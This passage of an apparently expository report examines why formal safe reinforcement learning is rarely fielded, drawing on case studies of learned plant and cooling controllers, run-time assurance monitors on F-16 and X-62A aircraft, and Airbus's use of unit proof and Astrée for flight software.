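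Even a successful proof would mainly have protected product quality and steady operation, because the interlocks and shutdown systems were there to handle larger deviations. A proof about the trained controller would also have to be repeated for each new version of the control model. Yokogawa's case study describes one from April 2022, and plant staff were later working on another. A shield for the liquid level, however, would need revision only when the plant changed in a relevant way.

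None of the companies reports attempting a formal proof or deciding against one. The engineers may have rejected a proof as too hard or unnecessary, or may never have considered one, so the case can't count as a failed attempt at formal safe RL.

### Google's cooling controller

Four years earlier, Google had given an AI system direct control of data-centre cooling. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had built a version in 2016 that advised the operators, but the operators found that carrying out the advice took too much work, which led to the new version (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*).

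Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It also checked its choice against a list of constraints written by the operators, and the local control system then checked the instructions against its own list. Google kept the controller within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Operators could switch from AI control to the conventional rules at any time.

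Google reports that savings, compared with the period before AI control, grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier claim of a 40% reduction from the 2016 system was criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

Sources disagree on whether the 2018 controller counts as RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it unless a public primary source establishes that it used RL rather than predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) calls it RL. The best evidence is a later paper by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo,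 Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) presents its method as RL and describes the core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. This supports the RL label, although the 2022 method looks only 15 minutes ahead and resembles predictive control in practice.

### Why the later trials did without a guarantee

Luo and colleagues tested their controller on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building. It alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each site and used about 9% and 13% less energy. Their paper also describes the guarantees that the engineers wanted, in more detail than Google's 2018 account or the ENEOS accounts.

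The controller had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions, such as the permitted range of a water temperature setting. The engineers guaranteed these by removing every action that broke one. Another 24 constraints applied to future sensor readings, such as the temperature the water would actually reach. Ten neural networks predicted these readings for each action, and the controller rejected an action if the average prediction plus the standard deviation of the ten predictions exceeded the limit. With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.2°F, an action would pass if the standard deviation was 0.5°F and fail if it was 1°F. This rule rejects more actions where the predictions differ widely, but it offers little protection where all ten networks make the same error.

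Luo and colleagues write that they found it impossible to guarantee hard constraints on future readings. They also write that these constraints "didn't need guarantees against violation", because the building managers could accept small breaches. The first statement supports the infeasibility explanation and the second supports substitution. Luo and colleagues do not mention trying a formal method. A guarantee that held with a stated probability, or for weather within stated bounds, might have been possible even though an absolute one was not.

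Such a guarantee would have needed a model of the chillers, pumps and cooling towers, with bounds on the weather, the building's cooling demand and sensor errors. The team had no accurate simulator of the plant. Scale and dirt gradually reduced the chillers' performance, and sensors drifted between recalibrations. Real data were also scarce, at around 300 samples a day. The learned shields of Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues used up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Collecting 20,000 samples for just one combination at the chiller plant would have taken more than two months, even if the engineers could have held the plant in the same state throughout.

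Luo and colleagues chose RL partly because, unlike conventional predictive control, it did not require a detailed physical model of every building. A formal guarantee would bring back much of that modelling work. A building owner who had already paid for a trustworthy model might reasonably prefer to use it for conventional predictive control instead of a learned controller.

Writing down the safety property was also difficult. The building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list all their constraints in mathematical form. Some of the constraints they supplied conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's own controller broke them. A proof based on the first list would have guaranteed the wrong property, or shown that no controller could comply. The engineers corrected the list during the trials.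 They were able to do this because Trane's controller took over whenever the learned one broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no action to take.

The trials did not lead to a publicly documented large rollout. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts them as two field experiments. In 2022, Luo and colleagues still described the algorithm as "used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers", but whether Google uses it in 2026 is unclear. Other companies have continued to work on RL for cooling. According to the 2024 review, the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS launched an RL system for cooling its network sites with the Vector Institute, a research institute. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% from a controller that learned from recorded data and ran in a production data centre.

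Researchers in this field know about stronger safety methods. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites work on shielding and on data-centre cooling with Lyapunov functions, which engineers can use to prove that a system returns towards a safe state by showing that some measured quantity keeps falling. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that correcting a controller's actions after it chose them led to far fewer temperature violations than adjusting its reward. But the route to production in *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, resembles the one at Yokkaichi. Developers train a controller in simulation, build guardrails, test it on hardware and then run it in "shadow mode", in which it makes decisions on live data but nobody carries them out.

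### How an independent safety system reduces the value of a proof

Japan has official guidance on how much safety plants should require of a learned component. A Yokogawa vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the companies reassured operators by keeping the existing interlocks and checked the model against a government guideline. However, the guideline was not independent of the project, because two of the people who brought the project about, one from each company, had served together on the committee that wrote the guideline.

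The Liaison Council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) set the demand according to the harm a mistake could cause and the role of people in preventing it. In simplified form, the levels are:

| Worst harm from a mistake | AI acts directly | A person confirms each decision | AI only supplies information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, or direct damage of at least ¥100 million | Full assessment or redesign | Full assessment or redesign | Full assessment or redesign |
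| Injuries needing treatment, or at least ¥10 million | Full assessment or redesign | Full assessment or redesign | Level 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than ¥10 million | Full assessment or redesign | Level 0.2 | Level 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | Level 0 | Level 0 | Level 0 |

A controller whose mistakes could cause scratches or a few million yen of damage has to meet level 0.2 while operators confirm its recommendations. Once it operates the valves itself, the plant must carry out a full safety assessment or change the design. But if interlocks ensure that its mistakes can't injure anyone or cause significant damage, the controller moves to the bottom row and needs only ordinary quality control, even if it acts directly.

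A proof makes little difference under this scheme. The full assessment uses safety integrity levels (SILs), an international scale from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. The guidelines bar learned components from SIL 2 and above, so even a controller with a perfect proof could not replace an interlock that must meet SIL 2. A shield might qualify as an "external safety mechanism", which monitors and corrects the learned component's output and lowers the required SIL by one. A simple range limiter built to the same standards does the same without an environment model.

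The economics point the same way. Let f be the number of times a year that the learned controller drives the plant to the point where an interlock must act, g the number from all other causes, such as failed pumps, and p the probability that the interlock fails when needed. The expected number of accidents a year is

(f + g) × p.

A proof about the learned controller can reduce f to zero but does not change g, so the plant still needs the interlock. If the controller caused no such event in the four years at Yokkaichi, the rule of thumb used earlier for test trips puts f below about 3/4 a year with 95% confidence. That alone is a poor safety record, since it allows for an accident every 16 months. If an interlock fails only once in a thousand demands, the same record implies that the controller would cause fewer than one accident in about 1,300 years.

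If an accident cost ¥1 billion, a proof would prevent only about ¥750,000 of expected accident losses a year, even at the pessimistic value of f. That would hardly pay for a few days of specialist work. The proof might save more by avoiding unnecessary shutdowns, up to ¥15 million a year if each one cost ¥20 million in lost production. For a plant with good interlocks, reliability may therefore be a better commercial argument for formal methods than accident prevention.

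The calculation assumes that the interlock fails independently of the controller's mistakes. A drifting sensor that feeds both could cause a controller error and disable the protection at the same time. The interlock must also protect against the harm in question. A level switch, for example, does not prevent slow corrosion.

### Where there is no safe fallback

Without an interlock, p is 1, and the same proof would be worth up to ¥750 million a year. Between these extremes, much depends on what the fallback has to do. A plant operator can stop the AI and adjust two valves by hand. A data centre can't turn off its cooling, because the servers would overheat, so its fallback is a conventional controller that must take over in time. An aircraft in flight needs a backup that can fly it, and aviation engineers have formally analysed such backup controllers.

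Where harm could be severe, the Japanese guidelines require a full assessment or a safer design, for example one with independent protection or more human involvement. If neither can lower the safety integrity required of the learned component to SIL 1 or below, the plant can't use it in that role. Substitution then can't explain the absence of proofs, because the proofs have no adequate substitute.

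One plant owner quoted in the guidelines would leave only non-critical facilities to AI, because nobody had assessed its reliability sufficiently. Another thought a high level of assessment was necessary but difficult to achieve. They wanted better assurance, though not necessarily a mathematical proof, and their comments show that existing safeguards did not satisfy every potential user. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) similarly expects operators of the largest supercomputers to be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser.

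The column and the cooling plants are thus a sample that favours the substitution explanation. Their owners could easily try a learned controller because people or conventional rules had run the equipment before and could do so again. An owner without such a fallback has more reason to seek a proof, but is less likely to have installed a learned controller.

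## Run-time assurance on aircraft

Aviation engineers use an architecture called run-time assurance to build a fallback into the aircraft. An untrusted primary controller flies the aircraft while a monitor tracks the aircraft's state and the controller's commands. A switching rule determines when a trusted backup controller takes over. Some designs adjust the primary controller's commands instead of replacing them.

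The safety argument does not depend on the primary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) says that the primary can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, and that engineers can change it without repeating the verification. The backup is easier to verify than the primary because it only has to keep the aircraft safe, not save fuel or win a dogfight.

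### When the backup must take over

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that can stay acceptable. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. Similarly, if a monitor switches to the backup only after the aircraft breaks a limit, it may be too late for the backup to recover.

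The condition for a sound monitor is that, from every state in which it leaves the primary in control, the backup can still keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, express this with a "recoverable region" R. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the system is in state s and takes action a, and let β(s) be the backup's action in s. R must satisfy two requirements:

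- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R.

The monitor lets the primary's action a through only if f(s, a) is in R. A system that starts in R therefore stays there forever, because at every step either the primary's action or the backup's keeps it in R.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 30 metres per second and its primary controller never slows down. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/(2b) = 900/10 = 90 metres to stop. Once a second, the monitor checks whether at least 90 metres will remain after another second at the present speed. The check passes at 200, 170 and 140 metres from the wall, so the primary controller keeps control. At 110 metres, another second would leave only 80, so the monitor switches to the backup, which stops the car 20 metres short of the wall.

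Another kind of monitor predicts what the primary will do and intervenes if the prediction ends in a crash, but it can intervene too late. With a three-second prediction, the monitor does nothing at 110 metres, because the car would still be 20 metres from the wall three seconds later. At 80 metres it predicts the crash and brakes, but the car needs 90 metres to stop and hits the wall at 10 metres per second. A four-second prediction would be enough at this speed but not at 60 metres per second, when the car covers 240 metres in four seconds and needs 360 to stop. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with counterexamples that this popular kind of rule does not guarantee safety.

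Miller and colleagues list shielding among the designs for run-time assurance. The shields described earlier permit an action if any policy could keep the system safe afterwards, and finding that out can mean analysing every state. A run-time monitor can instead check whether one particular backup manoeuvre would work from the current state, which is easier. It simulates the manoeuvre until the aircraft reaches a condition that engineers already know to be safe, such as a holding circle. The monitor is more cautious than a shield, since it rejects states from which only a different manoeuvre would keep the aircraft safe, but it avoids dividing the state space into bins. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the simulation checks separate points along the path, so a strict proof must also cover the gaps between them, and that predictions become less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

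### From Simplex to ground collision avoidance

The switching design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi described in a 1995 Carnegie Mellon University report. In the traditional version, according to Phan and colleagues, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over, which is safe but usually ends the mission.

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control from a backup controller to a neural network when a simulation predicts that the backup won't need to take over again for some time, or when the system is far enough from the switching boundary. While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, which are not executed, and an RL algorithm penalises the dangerous ones. They tested this kind of penalty on a pendulum-balancing task. Networks that learned only from the backup's replacement actions proposed an unrecoverable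 action in all 1,000 trials, while networks penalised for their own dangerous proposals never did. The result may not generalise, because a similar penalty did not help the shielded Snake controllers discussed earlier.

The best-known system of this type in service protects human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

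Auto GCAS's switching rule resembles the sound one because it uses the backup's predicted path, not the pilot's. Hobbs and colleagues call the system's manoeuvre "verified", but they don't describe a mathematical proof of the whole system. Nobody could prove that an F-16 with Auto GCAS never hits the ground, because the pilot can turn the system off. By design, it also does nothing during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

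These exceptions follow from the designers' priorities, which were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To decide what counted as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then required the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment for recovery.

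### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. Learned controllers first flew it in Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), AI agents from this programme and one of AFRL's own programmes made 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, manoeuvring against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems, but some differences between the flight and simulation results.

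The programme moved on to dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Kohler refers to machine learning in general, not specifically to RL, but a monitor of this kind works the same way however the primary controller was trained.

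The monitor on these flights, the X-62A's system of "safety trips", was much older than the agents. It checks more than 200 limits, and when the aircraft approaches one, it disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The Air Current describes the trips as "originally proven in the late 1990s" and unchanged for the AI flights. "Proven" here seems to mean that the trips had worked in testing and use, not that anyone had proved a theorem about them. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

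Two pilots sat in the cockpit. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they monitored the systems, switched between agents and never had to take over during the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023. Kohler says only that they never used the safety switch during the dogfights. The flights also had operating rules, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, which Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* lists among the criteria for breaking off an exercise.

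This arrangement let the developers change the agents quickly. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, and AFRL says the safety trips let engineers revise an agent and fly it again within hours. Run-time assurance is meant to give developers this freedom to change the primary controller, and here tested limits and human pilots provided it without a proof.

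Flights of learned or AI controllers have continued:

- In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*.
- In tests that the Air Force dates to April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* gives Lockheed Martin's count of 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 in eight flights.
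- In orbit, an RL-trained controller turned the small German satellite InnoCube to point in chosen directions. *LeLaR* (2025) describes it as the first successful demonstration of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit, with all the training done in simulation.

*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) reports that InnoCube's learned controller came within one degree of its target on each axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven. This is good evidence that the controller worked in space, but seven trials are too few to show that it rarely fails. Even if the trials were independent and typical, its failure rate could be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence.

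### A monitor with a theorem behind it

In September 2024 the X-62A also flew with a monitor whose design rests on a proof. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it with a human pilot as the primary. Their system, Guardrails, predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn now, and calculates the smallest safety margin h along that path. It then mixes the two sets of commands:

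command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh) and h is zero or more.

The constant β sets how sharply the backup's share of control rises as the margin shrinks. If β is 1, the backup has about 5% of the control at a margin of 3, about 90% at 0.1, and all of it at zero. By the theorem, an aircraft that starts in the safe region never leaves it, essentially because the backup has full control at the boundary and keeps the aircraft inside.

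The mathematical model has eight quantities, including altitude, position and roll angle. If each were divided into a hundred bins, a table like those of the earlier shields would need 10¹⁶ states. Guardrails simulates one manoeuvre instead. The model is very simple, treating the aircraft as a point and leaving out wind and the angle of the wings to the airflow.

Over five flights, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails completed all 14 test points and held the jet between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both. It enforced the g-force limit less exactly. In the model, capping the commanded force was enough to cap the actual force, but on the real jet the measured force exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the control system responds in a more complicated way than the model assumes. Singletary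 and colleagues suggest a larger margin or a better model. Singletary also heads a company that develops such safety systems, so flights by an independent team would be useful.

Other researchers have used an RL-trained network as the primary controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which such a network flew an X-62A and a monitor with formal guarantees steered it away from another aircraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) went from simulation to hardware, using drones in place of spacecraft. Their monitor enforced limits on position and speed.

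### Too cautious, or too trusting of the model

A monitor can be sound and still intervene too early. Guardrails became active relatively far from the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing against the limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some of it.

The caution comes partly from judging every state by what one backup can do. In the braking example, the monitor brakes even if the primary would turn off the road before the wall, because the backup can't steer. Miller and colleagues therefore optimise the switching rule, rewarding each step that the untrusted controller spends in control and penalising unsafe states. They prove that the rewards can be set so that, if the best switching rule has a total reward of zero or more, it is safe and no other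 safe rule does better on the original rewards.

A finite penalty can achieve this because their model has finitely many states, every action has one definite result, and the switching rule depends only on the present state. A run that reaches an unsafe state must therefore do so before it has visited every state, so engineers can make the penalty large enough to outweigh any reward collected on the way. Miller and colleagues used RL to search for good switching rules. In most of their simulated scenarios, which included aircraft following a leader and avoiding obstacles, the untrusted controller stayed in control significantly more than with existing methods.

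This is a good reply to the complaint about caution, although so far only in simulation. It also puts a learned component inside the part of the system that everyone has to trust. This is manageable in the basic model, where each starting state leads to only one possible run, so an engineer can check the rule by simulating that run until a state repeats. Wind, or an opponent who can choose what to do, makes many runs possible and the check much harder.

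Optimising the switching rule does not correct a wrong model. If the car's brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 112.5 metres to stop, and a monitor that brakes at 110 metres acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues propose bounding the uncertainty and requiring the backup to work everywhere within those bounds. A monitor designed for the weaker brakes would intervene at 140 metres. If the brakes turn out to be good, the car stops 50 metres from the wall.

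When the brakes are good, that safer monitor intervenes about 1.7 seconds before the last possible moment, compared with about 0.7 seconds for the first monitor. By the 1.5-second standard of Auto GCAS, the earlier intervention would be a nuisance, and pilots switch off systems that annoy them. This makes the two objections hard to answer separately, though better measurements of the brakes would help with both.

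### Does a proved monitor count as adoption?

Hobbs and colleagues use "shielding" and "run-time assurance" almost interchangeably when they discuss RL. If a shield is a monitor with a fallback, one could argue that aviation adopted much of formal safe RL years ago under another name. Whether that is right depends on what counts as formal safe RL.

Under a broad definition, any fielded monitor with a proved backup counts as partial adoption, even if the primary controller is a human, because the guarantee would be the same for a neural network. An engineering limit without a proof doesn't count. Auto GCAS is the strongest candidate, but calling it "verified" is a weaker claim than calling it "proved". Hobbs and colleagues define verification as determining whether a system meets its requirements, which engineers can do by testing. Unless the recovery manoeuvre and switching rule have a proof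 that they don't describe, Auto GCAS shows that the run-time assurance architecture is in service, but not that formal proofs are used with it.

A strict count requires an RL-trained primary, a proof for the monitor and backup, and routine service, all in the same system. None of the main aircraft examples has all three:

| System | Primary controller | Basis for trusting the monitor | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
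| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Verified manoeuvre and flight tests | In service since 2014 |
| X-62A safety trips | Machine-learning agents in the 2022–23 flights | Long use and testing | Test aircraft |
| Guardrails | Human pilot | Theorem for a simplified model, and flight tests | Test flights in 2024 |

If the broad count is right and a proof for Auto GCAS exists, the premise of the dispute is partly false. The infeasibility explanation could then apply only to properties harder than staying above the ground, and the main open question would be why nobody has connected a fielded monitor of this kind to a learned controller. Slow adoption or a lack of interest would seem a more likely reason than a technical barrier.

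On the strict count, the premise that formal safe RL is not used in the field still holds, but the case for infeasibility is somewhat weaker. Guardrails comes close to demonstrating the monitor on a full-size aircraft, though not the monitor combined with RL. This makes it hard to argue that known methods can't handle altitude limits or airspace boundaries on a real jet, at least if users accept a proof about a simplified model. Dogfighting is harder because guaranteeing that aircraft won't collide requires a model of everything the other pilot might do. Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding nearby aircraft to future work.

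The X-62A's safety trips are evidence for substitution. With tested limits and a pilot ready to take over, the school could fly learned controllers at what it considered low risk, so a proof would have added little. The evidence for lag is more mixed. The standards body ASTM International published a standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft in 2017 and a second version in 2021, so a complete absence of standards can't explain why proved monitors are rare there. But a standard for the architecture doesn't require anyone to prove the monitor correct, and a few years may be too short for a standard to change what manufacturers build.

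Substitution should weaken as the safety pilot leaves the cockpit. It is also weaker in commercial aviation, where a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule used earlier, showing this through testing would take about three billion hours without a failure. The Air Force is already testing stronger automatic limits. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the April 2026 flights included "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. If these rules reach uncrewed aircraft in service, they will count as adoption only if someone has proved that the aircraft can always recover when the rules intervene.

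## Airbus flight software: unit proof and Astrée

Airbus engineers have used mathematical proofs to verify flight software since 2002. This is an example of formal methods moving from theory into industrial use, though not of formal safe RL, because the programs are conventional code with no learned component. Enough dates are public to measure how long each stage took.

Airbus uses two main kinds of proof. *Unit proof* shows that a single function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) does what its specification requires. The other kind uses Astrée, a program that analyses other programs, to show that a complete application can't have run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Both prove things about the software, but neither proves that the aircraft is safe.

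### What engineers prove about one function

Unit proof goes back to a logic that the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare published in 1969. Its statements have the form

{P} program {Q},

which means that if condition P holds before the program runs, and the program finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. Edsger Dijkstra later showed how to calculate backwards from Q to the weakest P that guarantees it. Suppose that a program adds 3 to x, and that x must be at most 10 afterwards. Replacing x with x + 3 in the requirement gives x + 3 ≤ 10, so x must be at most 7 beforehand. At a branch, the calculation follows each path separately. If the condition that comes out at the start of the function is true for every permitted input, the function meets its requirement.

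Airbus engineers give a real example in Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues' *Formalise to automate* (2018). The function belongs to a driver for hardware that copies data without occupying the main processor, and it reports whether a transfer has finished. It reads a 32-bit status register in which one bit means "busy" and another means "error". In simplified form, the code is:

```
status = read(register)
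if the busy bit is set:         return BUSY
otherwise, if the error bit is: return ERROR
otherwise:                      return OK
```

The specification, or contract, has four requirements:

- The function reads the register exactly once.
- If the busy bit is set, it returns BUSY.
- If the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, it returns ERROR.
- If both bits are clear, it returns OK.

The first requirement matters because the hardware can change the register at any time. A function that read it twice could combine a busy bit from one moment with an error bit from another.

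The tool proves the second requirement by following each path through the code. On the first path, the function returns BUSY, as required. On the other two, the busy bit is clear, so the requirement does not apply. The other three requirements are equally simple, and the tool proves all four without human help. The proof covers all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) values of the register because the other 30 bits do not affect the proof.

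If the programmer had checked the error bit first, three tests would still pass: one with only the busy bit set, one with only the error bit set, and one with neither. The proof would fail, because with both bits set the function would return ERROR instead of BUSY. A careful tester would try that combination too, but the proof covers it even if nobody thinks of it.

The tool also checks that the cases in the contract cover every possible starting state, but it can't check that the contract describes the right behaviour. If an engineer misread the hardware manual and the whole team mistook another bit for the busy bit, the proof would succeed but the function would be wrong.

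Loops take more work because the number of passes isn't known in advance. The engineer usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. For a loop that searches a list, this could be "the item is not among the entries checked so far". *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris et al., 1999) notes that avionics code suits the method because its loops are simple, and gives filling an array and searching one as typical examples.

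### Why the proof had to replace tests

Randimbivololona and colleagues describe the experiment that led Airbus to adopt unit proof. Engineers at the French company that later became part of Airbus worked with the French atomic energy commission, CEA, which had developed a proof tool called Caveat. The engineers set four conditions for any such tool. It had to handle real avionics code written in C, ordinary software developers had to be able to use it, and it had to fit into the existing development process. The fourth condition was "early payback", meaning that proofs had to replace the most tedious and expensive tests instead of adding to them.

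Testing was expensive because DO-178B, the 1992 certification standard for airborne software, demanded so much of it. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), an article with co-authors from Airbus and Dassault Aviation, reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work. Airbus (2004) also complained about the cost of test equipment and test software, and about how hard it was to test a program's response to abnormal conditions. By 2018, verification accounted for about 70% of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software, according to Brahmi and colleagues.

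To test one function, an engineer had to choose test cases, write and debug a test program, run it on hardware that executed the same machine code as the flight computer, and analyse the results. With Caveat, the engineer wrote the property, ran the tool and read the result. If the proof failed, the tool displayed the part it could not prove, which the engineer could use to find inputs that broke the property.

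The team tried Caveat on three pieces of onboard software:

- One module calculated ten yes-or-no outputs from 32 inputs, and at least one output always had to be on. The inputs alone have about 4.3 billion combinations, so at a thousand tests a second it would take about 50 days to try them all. Caveat proved the property for every combination.
- Another function checked files before the computer loaded them. It had to reject a file name longer than 49 characters, for example, or a priority outside the permitted range for one type of application. The team wrote 20 such properties, and Caveat proved them all.
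- The third function converted bits from a hardware register into a code for the type of start-up. The formula for one of its properties was too complicated to write by hand, so the engineers had Caveat calculate part of it. Engineers would normally have checked this property on the real hardware, but the proof needed none.

For code like the file checks, the team estimated that proof took about 20% less time than testing. A week of training was enough for an ordinary software engineer. Caveat's developers were among the authors, so the estimate may be generous. Even a 20% saving is modest, though proof also covers every input.

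The saving is relevant to the substitution explanation, which is that users decline proofs because they already have cheaper safeguards. At Airbus, the existing safeguard was more expensive than the proof, and the proof could replace part of it. But the interlocks at Yokkaichi would have had to stay whatever anyone proved about the controller.

From 2004, Dassault Aviation experimented with automated proofs that its business-jet flight software stays within safe ranges even with abnormal inputs. The proofs were an alternative to a manual argument rather than to tests. Engineers had previously made that argument for every release, which took one person about a month. Setting up the automated proof also took about a month, so a company that expected to release its software only once would have had no economic reason to start. Later releases could reuse most of the set-up, which saved roughly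 a month each time.

### Into service, and into the standard

The 1999 team planned to introduce unit proof in 2001. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) reports that Airbus began transferring the tools to its development teams that year, and that the teams have used Caveat since 2002. Unit proof replaced some of the unit tests for critical software on the A380 airliner, and later on the A400M military transport and the A350.

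Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris write in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (2006) that Airbus introduced the method "quietly". Within the development process, it affected only the detailed design and the checking of individual functions.

Airbus adopted unit proof while the standard, DO-178B, still relied on reviews, analyses and tests and mentioned formal methods only briefly. It therefore had to persuade the certification authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative way of complying. It also had to get the proof tool, Caveat, qualified by showing that it gave the expected results on a set of representative cases, so the authorities' confidence in the tool rested partly on tests.

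One difficulty was coverage. The standard requires testers to measure how much of the code their tests have executed, because code that never ran may contain mistakes or do something nobody asked for. A proof doesn't execute the code, so there is nothing to measure. DO-178C, the revised standard, and DO-333, its supplement on formal methods, replace this measurement with four demands on engineers who use proofs:

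- They must verify every requirement completely and justify every assumption behind the proof.
- They must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition.
- They must show that data flow only between the inputs and outputs that the design connects.
- They must look for code that no requirement calls for, by review or another non-formal analysis.

Airbus met the last demand with a manual search for unreachable code. Proofs had already covered everything that could execute.

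Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) says the revision began in 2005 and was meant to finish in 2008, but the new standard appeared only in late 2011. By then Airbus had been using unit proof for nine years, and one of its certification experts had served on the group that revised the standard, so in this case industrial practice led to the standard.

The new standard did not bring rapid adoption elsewhere. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, February 2017) reported that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333, and blamed a lack of agreement on how to apply it. This explanation suited Moy's commercial interests, since Moy managed a competing proof product, SPARK, and was promoting a detailed process for meeting DO-333's requirements. Still, the lack of any acknowledged use after five years suggests that a missing standard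 had not been the main obstacle.

Airbus also had to replace Caveat when it became obsolete. In 2010 Caveat was proving about 96% of its tasks automatically. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017) reports that WP, the part of CEA's Frama-C toolset intended to replace it, proved less than half on the first benchmarks in 2011. WP's success rate on Airbus's test modules ranged from 35% to 100% by 2012, and from 81% to 100% by 2014. CEA and Airbus improved how the tool simplified formulas, fixed small faults in the prover and added ways for engineers to guide difficult proofs. WP reached the development teams in 2017. Replacing a working proof tool therefore took about seven years, even though Airbus already had specifications, expertise and the authorities' approval.

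### How Astrée looks for run-time errors

Unit proof requires someone to write a contract for every function. Astrée needs no contracts, because it checks every program for the same kinds of error. These include dividing by zero, using an array position that doesn't exist, and calculating a number too large for the computer to store.

Astrée uses *abstract interpretation*, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. A program that runs for hours with changing inputs has too many possible executions to examine one by one. Abstract interpretation calculates a larger but simpler set that contains all of them. If no execution in that set has an error, no real execution does either.

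The simplest version records only the lowest and highest values that each variable could have. Suppose a program reads a whole number between 0 and 10 from a sensor and then does the following:

| Step | What the analysis calculates | What can really happen |
|---|---|---|
| reading = sensor | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
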